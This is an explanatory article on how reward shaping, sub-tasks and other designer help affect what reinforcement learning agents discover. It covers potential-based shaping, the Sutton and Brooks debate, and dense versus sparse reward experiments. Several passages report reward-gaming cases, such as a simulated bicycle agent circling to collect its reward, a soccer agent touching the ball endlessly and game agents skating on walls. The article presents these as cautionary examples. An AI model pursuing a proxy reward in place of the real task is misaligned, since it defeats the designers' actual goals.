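# Hand-designed sub-tasks and open-ended discovery in reinforcement learning

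## The argument that more supervision means less discovery

In reinforcement learning, a program learns what to do by trying things and receiving a numerical score called the reward. In the simplest case, the reward depends only on the outcome, such as a win or a loss, and the program has to work out which of its earlier choices led to it. That can take a very long time, so designers often help by rewarding partial progress, dividing the task into pieces, supplying recordings of people doing it, grading each step or forbidding certain moves. Critics argue that the more of this help designers add, the more the program learns what they already had in mind and the fewer strategies it finds that they hadn't thought of.

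### A small example

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from the loading bay of a warehouse to the exit. The state is everything that matters about the robot's situation at a given moment, which here is just the square it stands on. In each state the robot takes an action, moving north, south, east or west. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. An episode is one run, from the loading bay to the exit or to a failure.

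The designer knows of one route out, which takes eight moves and passes through a door on the fourth, but not of a second, five-move route through a service hatch. Any move off these two routes runs into shelving and ends the episode. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the exit and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a sparse reward because it depends only on whether (or how soon) the robot completes the whole task. A dense reward would also score intermediate progress at many or all steps, for instance by adding reward for every metre gained towards the exit.

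The learner tries to maximize its return, which is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. The return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The hatch route is quicker, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, compared with 0.9⁷, or about 0.478, for the door route.

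A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. If the robot uses the hatch, the square next to the exit has a value of 1, the square before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on back to 0.656 at the loading bay. V* is the value function of the best policy. If the robot had V*, it would not need to plan ahead, since it could always step to the open neighbouring square with the highest value. But it doesn't have V* at the start, so it must estimate values from experience.

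To gain experience, an agent has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. A robot that moves at random makes the right five moves in a row once in 1,024 episodes on average, and the right eight once in 65,536. Until it first succeeds, every episode returns zero and gives it nothing to learn from. After that, the robot can earn reward by repeating the same route, but it must leave that route to find out whether a better one exists.

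### Scoring an action and naming the right one

The warehouse reward is evaluative feedback. It measures how good the robot's choices were, but not whether others would have been better. Instructive feedback gives the correct action, whatever the learner did. If the designer painted an arrow on each square, the arrows would be instructive feedback. A program that learned to reproduce them would be doing supervised learning, which fits a program to examples labeled with the right answers.

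Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of learning with someone looking for mobile phone reception. The signal bars measure how good the current spot is, but they don't show where the best spot is or even which way to step next, so the caller has to walk around. In a supervised version of the task, someone would give the caller a list of the places with the best reception.

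A supervised learner receives pairs (x, y), with each x drawn from a fixed distribution D(x). It looks for a function h that minimizes the expected loss, Σ D(x) L(y, h(x)), where L measures how far the guess h(x) is from the right answer y. A reinforcement learner, in the simplest case, looks for the single x* that maximizes an unknown reward R(x), and it chooses which x to try. Its regret at any x is R(x*) − R(x), which it cannot calculate without knowing x*.

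Someone searching a telephone directory can recognise the right name on sight, but a learner can only discover which of two options is better by examining both, because being better is a relative property. Barto and Dietterich add that any supervised task can be turned into a reinforcement learning task by giving larger rewards for smaller errors. The reverse is generally impossible, because a reinforcement learning task doesn't supply the right answers.

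Barto and Dietterich also describe a program that learns to drive only by imitating a good driver. It has examples only of the positions a good driver gets into. If a small error puts a wheel off the road, it has no examples to follow, and even a copy that is right 99.99% of the time could crash from there. A program that learns from its own crashes can learn to keep away from the edge of the lane. They conclude that such a learner can end up better than the best human expert, and they cite TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s. Experts changed how they played certain positions after studying its learned policy.

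Barto and Dietterich warn that modern methods can blur the line between supervised and reinforcement learning, and most of the help that designers give falls somewhere between the two. A bonus for reaching the door is still a score, because it doesn't tell the learner which moves to make. But suppose the designer gives a reward at every square, and always gives the largest one for the move the designer would make. A learner that takes the best-rewarded move at each step then acts exactly as if it had been taught with arrows painted on the squares.

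### The argument in four steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the critics' argument runs:

1. Designers supply intermediate targets, such as bonuses, sub-tasks, demonstrations, grades for single steps, or rules.
2. Training optimises the agent for those targets, alongside the task itself or in place of it.
3. The targets encode only strategies that the designers know.
4. Training therefore finds strategies unknown to the designers less often.

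The claim that targets encode only known strategies is probably the easiest to doubt. A penalty for running the battery flat doesn't specify a route. Demonstrations from a thousand people may contain tricks the designer doesn't know. Targets can also produce behaviour that nobody planned, though it may not serve the real goal. For example, a chess program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

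The conclusion also assumes a comparison: the agent discovers things less often than it would have, presumably, with the same amount of training and no help. If the agent would never reach the exit without help, it would discover nothing, and help could hardly make it discover less. Much of the disagreement is about how common this situation is.

### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known general form of the argument is in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton observed that researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their agents. He argued that this always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but that in the long run progress levels off and the built-in knowledge even holds it back. In his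 account, the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposing approach, which applies large amounts of computation to search and learning.

His first example is chess. The methods that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Search also outperformed encoded human knowledge in Go 20 years later, this time combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models won a 1970s competition against systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

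Sutton concedes that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, which matters a great deal to a team that has to train an agent now, with a fixed budget and a deadline. His explanation of the long run is also partly about how researchers behave. He allows that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but says that in practice they tend to, because time spent on one is taken from the other and researchers become committed to their approach.

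These cases show how well systems performed over decades in which computation kept getting cheaper, but not how many new strategies the systems found. Sutton mentions discovery only at the end of the essay, where he asks for "agents that can discover like we can" and argues that building in what people have already discovered makes it harder to see how discovery is done. The history therefore supports a claim about research programmes, and applying that claim to a single training run needs separate evidence.

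The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved rather than gone away. One of his examples is the convolutional neural network, one of the great successes in image labelling, whose designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks estimated that making the network learn this for itself would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. Sutton also mentions convolution, as one of the few notions that modern vision systems keep. Where designers build in less, Brooks argues, people still do the work of labelling the training images, choosing the network and designing the training regime. He calls the claim that AI succeeds without this work "sleight of hand". He also gives an example of knowledge that should have been built in. A network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign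 with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake people avoid because they know that stop signs are red.

Much of the rest of the reply concerns the resources that methods need: data sets with billions of examples, computing bills that only very large companies can pay, and self-driving cars that use about 2,500 watts for computation when a human brain uses 20. These objections affect who has the resources to use a method, but they do not settle what it can discover.

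The point about relocated ingenuity is harder to dismiss, and it applies to reinforcement learning as much as to vision. The warehouse robot's designers chose its four moves, decided that hitting a shelf ends the episode and set γ to 0.9. Every agent depends partly on its designers' ideas, so it makes sense to compare agents by how much help they receive, or what kind.

### Rewards from raters and rewards from the world

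Six years later, Sutton restated the case for the age of large language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, who led the work on Go at Google DeepMind. Silver and Sutton object to rewards that rest on human "prejudgement", such as an expert's rating of a cake recipe that nobody has baked yet. They call a reward grounded when it measures a consequence, such as how the cake tastes to someone who eats it. They suggest many other sources of grounded reward, among them exam results, resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and the tensile strength of a material. They argue that an agent trained on prejudged rewards usually meets an "impenetrable ceiling", because it cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate.

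Silver and Sutton make a similar point about reasoning. An agent that had learned from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one that had learned from it 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton expect that an agent that couldn't test ideas against the world in this way would only repeat what people already believe.

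As evidence, they cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then used reinforcement learning to generate a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. They also cite AlphaZero, which learned board games by self-play, and the reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by rewarding it without teaching it how to solve the problems.

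The ceiling seems real, but Silver and Sutton put it too low when they write that agents trained on human judgement cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. Barto and Dietterich describe tasks that few people or none can perform well but that people can evaluate, such as master-level chess. A rater can recognise a good move that they would never have found. An agent that copies people is therefore limited to roughly what they can do, but one trained on their scores can improve up to the limit of what they can recognise. AlphaProof is mixed evidence, since it started from human proofs.

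Silver and Sutton also keep a role for people. In their proposed scheme, a user states a goal such as better fitness, and a neural network turns it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and step counts. The network is then corrected over time based on the user's satisfaction. They expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning. They also acknowledge that earlier agents, which learned in simulators, never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, and that human data gave language models a breadth those agents lacked.

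Both men have since founded companies on these ideas. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reported that Silver's start-up was valued at $5 billion and aimed to build superintelligence using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton left Keen, John Carmack's company, to start his own laboratory. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, he wants an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the same figure Brooks had cited against him. The notes to Sequoia Capital's podcast episode with Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, describe the goal as agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us".

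Sutton accepts sub-tasks but insists that the agent, not the designer, should define them. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reported on a July 2026 talk in which Sutton presented OaK ("options and knowledge"), a design for an agent that would constantly set itself sub-problems and learn a skill for bringing about each relevant feature of its situation. Sutton admitted that nobody can build the full design yet.

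### Three questions to ask of any form of help

"Help" covers things that act on learning in quite different ways. Three questions separate them, and the warehouse puts numbers on each.

The designer's help can change which policy scores best. Suppose the designer gives the robot a bonus b for going through the door. The bonus arrives on the fourth move, so at the loading bay it is worth 0.9³b. The door route now returns 0.478 + 0.729b, while the hatch route still returns 0.656. Any bonus above about 0.244 makes the door route the best-scoring policy. More training won't fix this, because a better learner will settle on the door more reliably.

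Supervision can make some policies impossible. The designer might fix two sub-tasks, first reach the door and then reach the exit, and train the robot on each in turn. No policy that follows this plan uses the hatch, however large the reward at the exit. A rule against entering service areas would have the same effect.

The bonus can change which policy finite training finds, even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. With the hatch open and a bonus of 0.1, the hatch route still scores higher than the door route, by 0.656 to 0.551. But consistently finding the better route is harder for a very simple learner that moves at random until it earns a reward, then repeats the moves that earned it and experiments only beyond them. Random moves reach the door once in 256 episodes and get out through the hatch once in 1,024, so this learner finds the door first in four runs out of five and ends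 up with the slower route in those runs. Without the bonus, it finds the hatch first in 64 runs out of 65, but takes about two and a half times as long to get out at all.

| Help from the designer | Best-scoring route | Can the robot use the hatch? | Runs that settle on the hatch | Average episodes before it learns a way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hatch | Yes | 64 in 65 | About 1,000 |
| Bonus of 0.1 at the door | Hatch | Yes | 1 in 5 | About 400 |
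| Bonus of 0.3 at the door | Door | Yes | 1 in 5 | About 400 |
| Two fixed sub-tasks | Door | No | None | About 500 |

The two bonuses give the same results for this learner, but the results will differ if the robot keeps exploring from the loading bay, because it will eventually find the hatch. With the bonus of 0.1, it will then switch to the hatch for good. With the bonus of 0.3, it will go back to the door after learning that the hatch returns 0.656 against 0.697 for the door.

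This example favours the critics because the unknown route is short and therefore easy to find by chance. If the hatch were bricked up, the unaided robot would need 65,536 episodes on average to get out once, compared with about 510 with the bonus. If the hatch were instead just beyond the door, the bonus would make the robot more likely to discover it, because the robot would reach that area far more often, even though the designer didn't know the hatch was there.

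### What counts as a novel strategy

The argument predicts that agents with more supervision will find fewer unknown strategies. To test this, researchers have to count those strategies, so they need to specify who a strategy must be unknown to.

A strategy may count as new if the designers didn't already know it. This is the easiest test to pass, and the result depends as much on what the designers know as on what the agent does. The engineer may not know about the hatch even if the night shift does. The chess program that captures pieces and loses also passes, unless the test requires the strategy to succeed at the real task.

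One test of whether a strategy is new is whether it is absent from the training data. This test is nearly useless for an agent that learns without human examples, because even an opening that people have played for centuries would count as new. It is also very hard to carry out for a language model that has been trained on a large part of what people have written. Another difficulty is deciding how different two solutions must be to count as separate. AlphaProof generated a thousand times as many proofs as it started with, but the number of proofs doesn't show how many new ideas they contain.

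A strategy may also be better than any known method. Measurement can often settle this, though an agent may win through speed or precision while using familiar ideas, and a new idea may lose. Changes in how experts behave are useful supporting evidence. TD-Gammon changed how experts play backgammon, and Silver and Sutton say that AlphaZero's strategies changed how people play chess and Go. Their remark that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians is harder to assess, because it concerns style and they offer no measure of it.

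A workable definition of a novel strategy is a successful way of doing the task that was in neither the designers' specification nor the training examples. A stricter standard would require the strategy to beat every known method, which the hatch would do only if nobody in the warehouse was already going out that way.

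## Extra rewards for progress and when they change the best policy

The bonus for reaching the warehouse door is an example of reward shaping, which means adding rewards to those of the task to speed up learning. The agent trains on the sum R + F, where R is the task's own reward and F is the shaping reward, but its designers care only about R. If they choose F badly, the agent can score best by doing something other than the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to choose F that avoids this problem in any task, including tasks with solutions the designers have never thought of.

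### Agents that collected the bonus and ignored the task

In the best-known failure, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried to train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, since it earned reward on one half of each circle and lost nothing on the other. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

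In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a robot soccer player that received a reward for getting the ball as well as for scoring. It learned to "vibrate", touching the ball over and over, and never tried to score. Parr gives this as a lecture example without details of the system, so it illustrates the problem but adds little evidence.

*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes agents trained to play a team sport on roller skates in a video game. The agents earned a reward of 2 for each point they scored and smaller rewards for passing checkpoints. The developers also wanted them to skate on the walls, so they gave the player with the ball up to 0.003 for doing so, depending on its height. An agent would have to collect the maximum wall reward 667 times to match one point, but the agents stopped playing the game and skated on the wall, where the reward was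 more immediate.

Small bonuses can outweigh a large prize. Suppose an agent starts three steps from a goal worth 10, the episode ends when it gets there, and γ is 0.99. The prize arrives on the third step, so without bonuses, walking straight to the goal returns 0.99² × 10, or about 9.8, while wandering forever returns 0.

Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step closer to the goal, with no penalty for a step back. Walking straight to the goal returns 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 9.8, or about 12.8. But an agent that steps forward and back forever collects the bonus on every other step, which returns 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.3. The best policy therefore never reaches the goal, and the same is true for any bonus above about 0.21.

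### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proposed giving each state s a score Φ(s), which they called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer can choose any scores. Whatever they are, adding F leaves the best policy unchanged.

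Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and so on along the path. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the agent continues forever and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer can remove that term by giving the final state a potential of zero.

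In both cases shaping adds exactly −Φ(s₀) to the return, whichever path the agent takes. This changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The same reasoning applies from any state. In state s, shaping lowers the value of every action by Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. Klassen points out that this shift is the same for every policy, not only the best one. A policy slightly below the best shaped return is therefore below the best real return by the same amount. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact best policy.

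In the example, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so the start has a potential of −3 and the goal has 0. A step from three squares away to two gives 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and the step back gives −0.97. Stepping back and forth forever now returns 3, and walking to the goal returns 3 + 9.8 = 12.8. The gap is 9.8, the same as before the designer added the extra reward. Each round trip still gives a little reward, but it's no advantage to the agent, since standing still forever would also return 3.

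*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) relates this to conservative fields in physics. Height on a hillside is a familiar example. A hiker who walks in a loop finishes at the same height they started, however much they climbed along the way.

The result weakens one part of the critics' argument. A designer who doesn't know about the warehouse hatch could give the highest potentials to the squares leading to the door, and the hatch route would still score best, because the potentials don't change which policy is best.

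### Why other bonuses carry a risk

Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential-based form is necessary when the designer can't assume anything further about the task. Any other added reward may make a worse policy come out best. (Multiplying all the task's rewards by a positive number is also harmless, because it only changes the units.) In Parr's version, every shaping reward that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in at least one task.

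A bonus that is not potential-based still does no harm in many tasks. The warehouse bonus of 0.1 is not potential-based, because it adds about 0.07 to the return of the door route and nothing to that of the hatch route, but the hatch route still has the higher return. If the hatch route took seven moves instead of five, it would return 0.531. That is more than the door route's 0.478 without the bonus but less than its 0.551 with it, so the bonus would change the best route. A designer who doesn't know about the hatch can't tell whether the bonus will have this effect.

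Designers who know more about the task can add more kinds of reward without changing the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Bahrpeyma reviews methods that give a similar guarantee for bonuses that depend on the agent's history, provided they subtract every bonus in full by the end of the episode.

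Milestone bonuses usually lack the guarantee because the agent gets to keep them. A potential-based milestone gives the agent a bonus and later takes it back. Suppose every warehouse square beyond the door has a potential of 1 and everything else has 0. With γ = 0.9, the robot gains 0.9 on passing the door, loses 0.1 on each of the next three moves, and loses 1 on reaching the exit. After discounting, these rewards sum to exactly zero. The robot gets an early signal that the door is worth reaching, but the bonus adds nothing to the total return from going through it.

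If an agent should earn the reward for a milestone only once, the state has to record which milestones it has passed. Ng and colleagues did this in a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. They based the potential on the number of flags collected and a rough estimate of the steps needed for the whole task. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, used the same approach for agents that had to block lasers for one another. They gave a potential-based reward for each agent's first crossing of each laser, and the agents learned a good policy much faster than without it.

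Penalties for stagnation have a similar problem. Suppose the designer measures progress along the route to the door and subtracts 0.06 from the reward for every move that makes no progress, meaning only to stop the robot from dawdling. The first four moves towards the hatch then count as stagnation. Their penalties total about 0.21, which lowers the return of the hatch route from 0.656 to about 0.45, below the door's 0.478. Using the same measure of progress as a potential would have kept the hatch route ranked above the door route.

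Parr mentions that some designers use the potential-based form but leave out the discount, rewarding the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the three-step example, reaching the goal is then worth 12.8 and stepping back and forth is worth 0.5. Reaching the goal is still better, but the gap has grown from 9.8 to 12.3. Since leaving out the discount changes how much better one policy is than another, it could reverse the ranking of two policies whose values are closer.

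### When the episode ends

The proof relies on the final state having a potential of zero. Without that condition, even a constant bonus can change the best policy. Suppose the designer of the three-step task adds 0.2 to the reward on every step. The agent can now stay away from the goal and earn 0.2 per step forever, for a discounted return of 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20. Walking to the goal earns only about 10.4, because the episode ends and the extra rewards stop.

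This bonus looks potential-based because a potential of −20 in every state gives F = 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = 0.2. But the goal's potential is also −20, which causes the problem. Setting it to zero raises the last step's shaping reward from 0.2 to 20 and restores the original gap.

| Reward added to the three-step task | Walking to the goal | Stepping back and forth forever | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
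| None | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 1 for each step closer | 12.8 | 50.3 | −37.5 |
| Potential equal to minus the distance | 12.8 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| The same, without the discount | 12.8 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| 0.2 on every step | 10.4 | 20.0 | −9.6 |
| The same, with the goal's potential set to 0 | 29.8 | 20.0 | 9.8 |

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that when a time limit cuts an episode short, the agent's final state also needs a potential of zero. This requirement is easy to overlook because nothing else about that state is special.

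### The same best policy can be harder to find

The theorem covers the best-scoring policy, but training may stop long before the agent finds it. For a learner that keeps a table of estimated values for each action, potential-based shaping usually has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and adding Φ(s) to the starting estimates. Bahrpeyma gives the conditions, one of which is that the learner chooses actions by comparing their values within a state. In that setting, shaping provides a first guess that experience gradually corrects.

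How long this takes can depend on the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using V* itself as the potential, so every correct move earned a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other move earned less. Agents whose estimates started at 0.01 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. When estimates start too high, every move turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try all of them many times. When they start too low, the first poor move the agent tries looks better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it.

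Müller and Kudenko fix this by shifting the potential of every non-final state by a constant that matches the starting estimates. In another grid experiment with a reward only at the goal, they started the estimates at −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. When they instead gave the agent a reward of −1 for every step, the matching shift worked in some runs and failed in others. The shift had made the potentials of non-final states very low, so ending the episode anywhere brought a large reward. Some agents kept returning to a square where they had once run out of time.

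The potentials in these grids pointed towards the only goal. A potential that points away from a good strategy should make learning worse. Parr says that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but that the damage is limited because the best policy is unchanged. With a fixed training budget, however, training may end before the agent finds that policy. The simple warehouse learner, which repeats whatever first earned it a reward, would still settle on the door in four runs out of five if its door bonus were potential-based.

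### Advice that does not fit the formula

Accounts differ on how often designers use potential-based shaping. Parr says everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues write that it is rare in practice and that designers of some large systems rely on heavily hand-made rewards. One reason may be that people often find it hard to turn what they know into a score for every state. Someone watching a robot might find it easier to reward individual moves.

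*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) examined an earlier method designed to accept such advice, called dynamic potential-based advice. During training, the method learned a potential Φ(s, a) for each action in each state. This potential estimated the action's value in a second task, whose rewards were the expert's rewards with their signs reversed. The agent's shaping reward was the discounted change in the potential. The method's inventors claimed that this would leave the best policy unchanged as long as all the potentials started at zero.

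Behboudian and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. The shaping rewards still cancel along a path, but they leave minus the current potential of the action taken, and the starting value of zero matters only on the first step. Two actions in the same state can have different potentials, so shaping can change which one looks better. Once the potential has settled, the rule for learning it makes the shaping reward equal, on average, to the expert's original reward, so the agent again earns reward for following the advice, even when the advice is bad.

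They tested this on a grid of four squares with a reward of 1 at the goal and an expert who gave 1 for every move away from it. An agent using the earlier method never learned the best route, even when they made it explore more. They corrected the method by adding the current potential back before the agent chose an action. With this correction, the agent found the best route despite the bad advice. But when the expert gave good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potentials kept becoming more negative during training, so the correction subtracted more than the shaping had added.

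Behboudian and colleagues' own alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of following the advice separately and uses it to bias its choice of actions, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. It reached the best policy despite bad advice, and good advice sped up learning on a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task. In the four-square test, however, they let the weight fade over 5 episodes when the advice was bad and over 50 when it was good. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't tune the fade this way, although a slower fade should only delay learning the best policy.

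### Learning faster by exploring less

Gupta and colleagues studied why shaping speeds up learning. Without hints about where the reward is, any general exploration method must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. They showed that a rough estimate of each state's value lets an agent skip large parts of the task.

They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. In their version, the designer also supplies Ṽ(s), a rough estimate of V*(s). They assume that V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state for some β ≥ 1, so Ṽ is never too low by more than a factor of β.

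The algorithm gives smaller exploration bonuses where Ṽ is low, and it caps its estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s). If this cap makes one action look worse than another in the same state, the agent stops taking the worse-looking action after a limited number of tries. It also stops visiting any state that it could reach only through such actions.

Gupta and colleagues measured regret, the total return lost over T episodes compared with always following the best policy. The part of their bound that grows with √T depends on the states that remain after pruning, while the part from ruling out the others grows only with the logarithm of T. If pruning removes most of the states, the bound can be far smaller.

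The maze experiments are consistent with this. Shaping helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the agent could rule out the other half. It helped less when the agent started at one end and had only one way to go. In both cases, Ṽ was the true V* multiplied by random factors. That is a reasonable way to check a theorem, but it gives the agent a guide that roughly shows where all the value is, including any route a human designer would have missed. Very inaccurate estimates slowed learning, especially in the corridors.

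If their assumption holds, the cap is never below the true value, so the pruned region can't contain a better strategy. But the assumption has to hold in every state, including those the designer knows nothing about. In the warehouse, the first square on the way to the hatch has a true value of 0.729. A designer who thinks it is a dead end might estimate its value at 0.1. With β = 1.5, the cap is 0.15, so the first move towards the hatch looks worth at most 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, compared with 0.478 for the door route. The robot soon stops going that way. Even if it had already left through the hatch once, the cap would still limit the square's estimated value to 0.15. A cap that is too low can therefore permanently prevent the robot from learning to use the hatch, whereas a poor potential can delay its discovery.

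The assumption holds for that square only if β is at least 7.3. Gupta and colleagues suggest trying several values of β during training and favouring those that bring higher returns, which could keep the hatch from being ruled out if one of the values is large enough. In their tests this worked about as well as knowing β in advance, except when β was large. A larger β also rules out fewer states, so protecting unknown strategies this way reduces the time that shaping saves.

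## Experiments comparing dense and sparse rewards

Researchers can calculate the best route out of the warehouse, but they don't know in advance the best way for a robot arm to reach across a table. They therefore train the same learning algorithm with different rewards and compare the results. They usually measure how fast the agent learns and how well it does the task after training. They rarely check whether it found a method its designers hadn't thought of, so most of these experiments test only whether intermediate rewards leave the agent with a worse policy than it would have learned without them.

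### A reward of −1 for every step

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared dense and sparse rewards most directly, in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. They used Reacher, a simulated task in which an arm with two joints has to move its fingertip to a randomly placed target. The hard version has a smaller target than the easy one.

The dense reward was 1 for each step with the fingertip inside the target, and minus the distance to the target otherwise. A second reward was also 1 inside the target but 0 everywhere else. Episodes with these two rewards lasted 1,000 steps, long enough to make it worth staying on the target.

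The third reward, called minimum-time, was −1 for every step until the fingertip reached the target and had almost stopped moving, which ended the episode. If the arm ran out of time first, the researchers moved it to a new starting position, left the target where it was and subtracted a penalty for the time the reset took. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20, an agent that ran out of time three times and then succeeded in 25 steps would get a return of −385.

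Thirty agents were trained with each reward, using the same algorithm (soft actor-critic, or SAC) and the same settings. The dense-reward agents learned fastest, and the minimum-time agents learned slowest and least consistently. But by the end of training, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version and twice as fast in the hard one, and they stayed on it for longer.

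Vasan and colleagues also scored the minimum-time agents by the dense reward, which those agents had never received. The minimum-time agents did about as well as the agents trained on the dense reward in the easy version, and better in the hard version. So the agents trained on the dense reward hadn't found the policy that scores highest on it. The explanation therefore can't be that the dense reward made the wrong policy score best, as the bonus of 0.3 did in the warehouse.

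However, the experiment changed more than the reward. The minimum-time task required the arm to come almost to rest on the target, which agents trained with the other two rewards often failed to do. A minimum-time agent also gets a new target as soon as it succeeds, while an agent in a 1,000-step episode keeps the same target until the episode ends. Practice with more targets may account for part of the improvement.

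### How often an untrained agent succeeds

Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained agent, moving at random, reached the target in 20,000 steps, to find out when a sparse reward is enough. The more often it reached the target, the better the agent learned later. They concluded that reaching it 10 times in 20,000 steps was enough. Their algorithm stores its last 100,000 steps and learns from random batches of 256, so at that rate about one batch in eight contains a success.

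The number of times the agent hits the target depends on the time limit. A longer limit gives the agent more time to find the target, but it can leave the agent stuck somewhere uninformative. On a Franka robot arm, random movement reached the target 12.6 times on average with a limit of 3 seconds, 13.0 times with 6 seconds and 7.8 times with 30 seconds. Vasan and colleagues recommend tuning the limit to get more hits, because doing so doesn't change the minimum-time task.

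They then trained four real robots from camera images, with a reward of −1 for every step. A Franka arm had to bring its wrist camera close to a bean bag, and a UR5 arm had to move its fingertip to a red blob on a screen. Two small wheeled robots had to drive to a green sticky note and to a charger. All four learned their tasks within about four and a half hours of robot experience. On the two arms, though, the minimum-time agents were only marginally faster than agents trained with a dense reward, whereas in simulation they had been much faster.

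All four robots passed the test of 10 hits, partly because of how the researchers defined success. The robot looking for the sticky note succeeded when the note filled 20% of its camera image. A stricter definition would have made chance successes rarer. When a task needs a strict definition, the researchers suggest starting with a looser one and tightening it during training, which is also a form of help from the designer.

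By the same rule, the warehouse robot would not need a bonus if the hatch were open, because moving at random would get it out roughly a dozen times in 20,000 moves. With the hatch bricked up, it would get out about once in 100,000 moves.

### Tasks where progress rewards did as well or better

Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to align crystals, a slow job that physicists usually do by hand. The agent sees the pattern of spots that x-rays make when they scatter off the crystal. It turns the crystal by up to 10 degrees around each of two axes per step, until a chosen axis of symmetry is within 5 degrees of the beam. The dense reward at step t was

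100(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀√t)

where dₜ is the angle left to the nearest target after step t and d₀ is the angle at the start. The agent also received 100 for reaching the target within 50 steps.

This reward isn't potential-based, but the agent can't profit from going in circles as the bicycle agent did. Moving backward loses as much reward as moving forward the same distance would gain at that step, and the reward for progress shrinks over time. An agent that went back and forth could gain a little reward, but its progress rewards could never total more than 100, and it would miss the reward of 100 for finishing.

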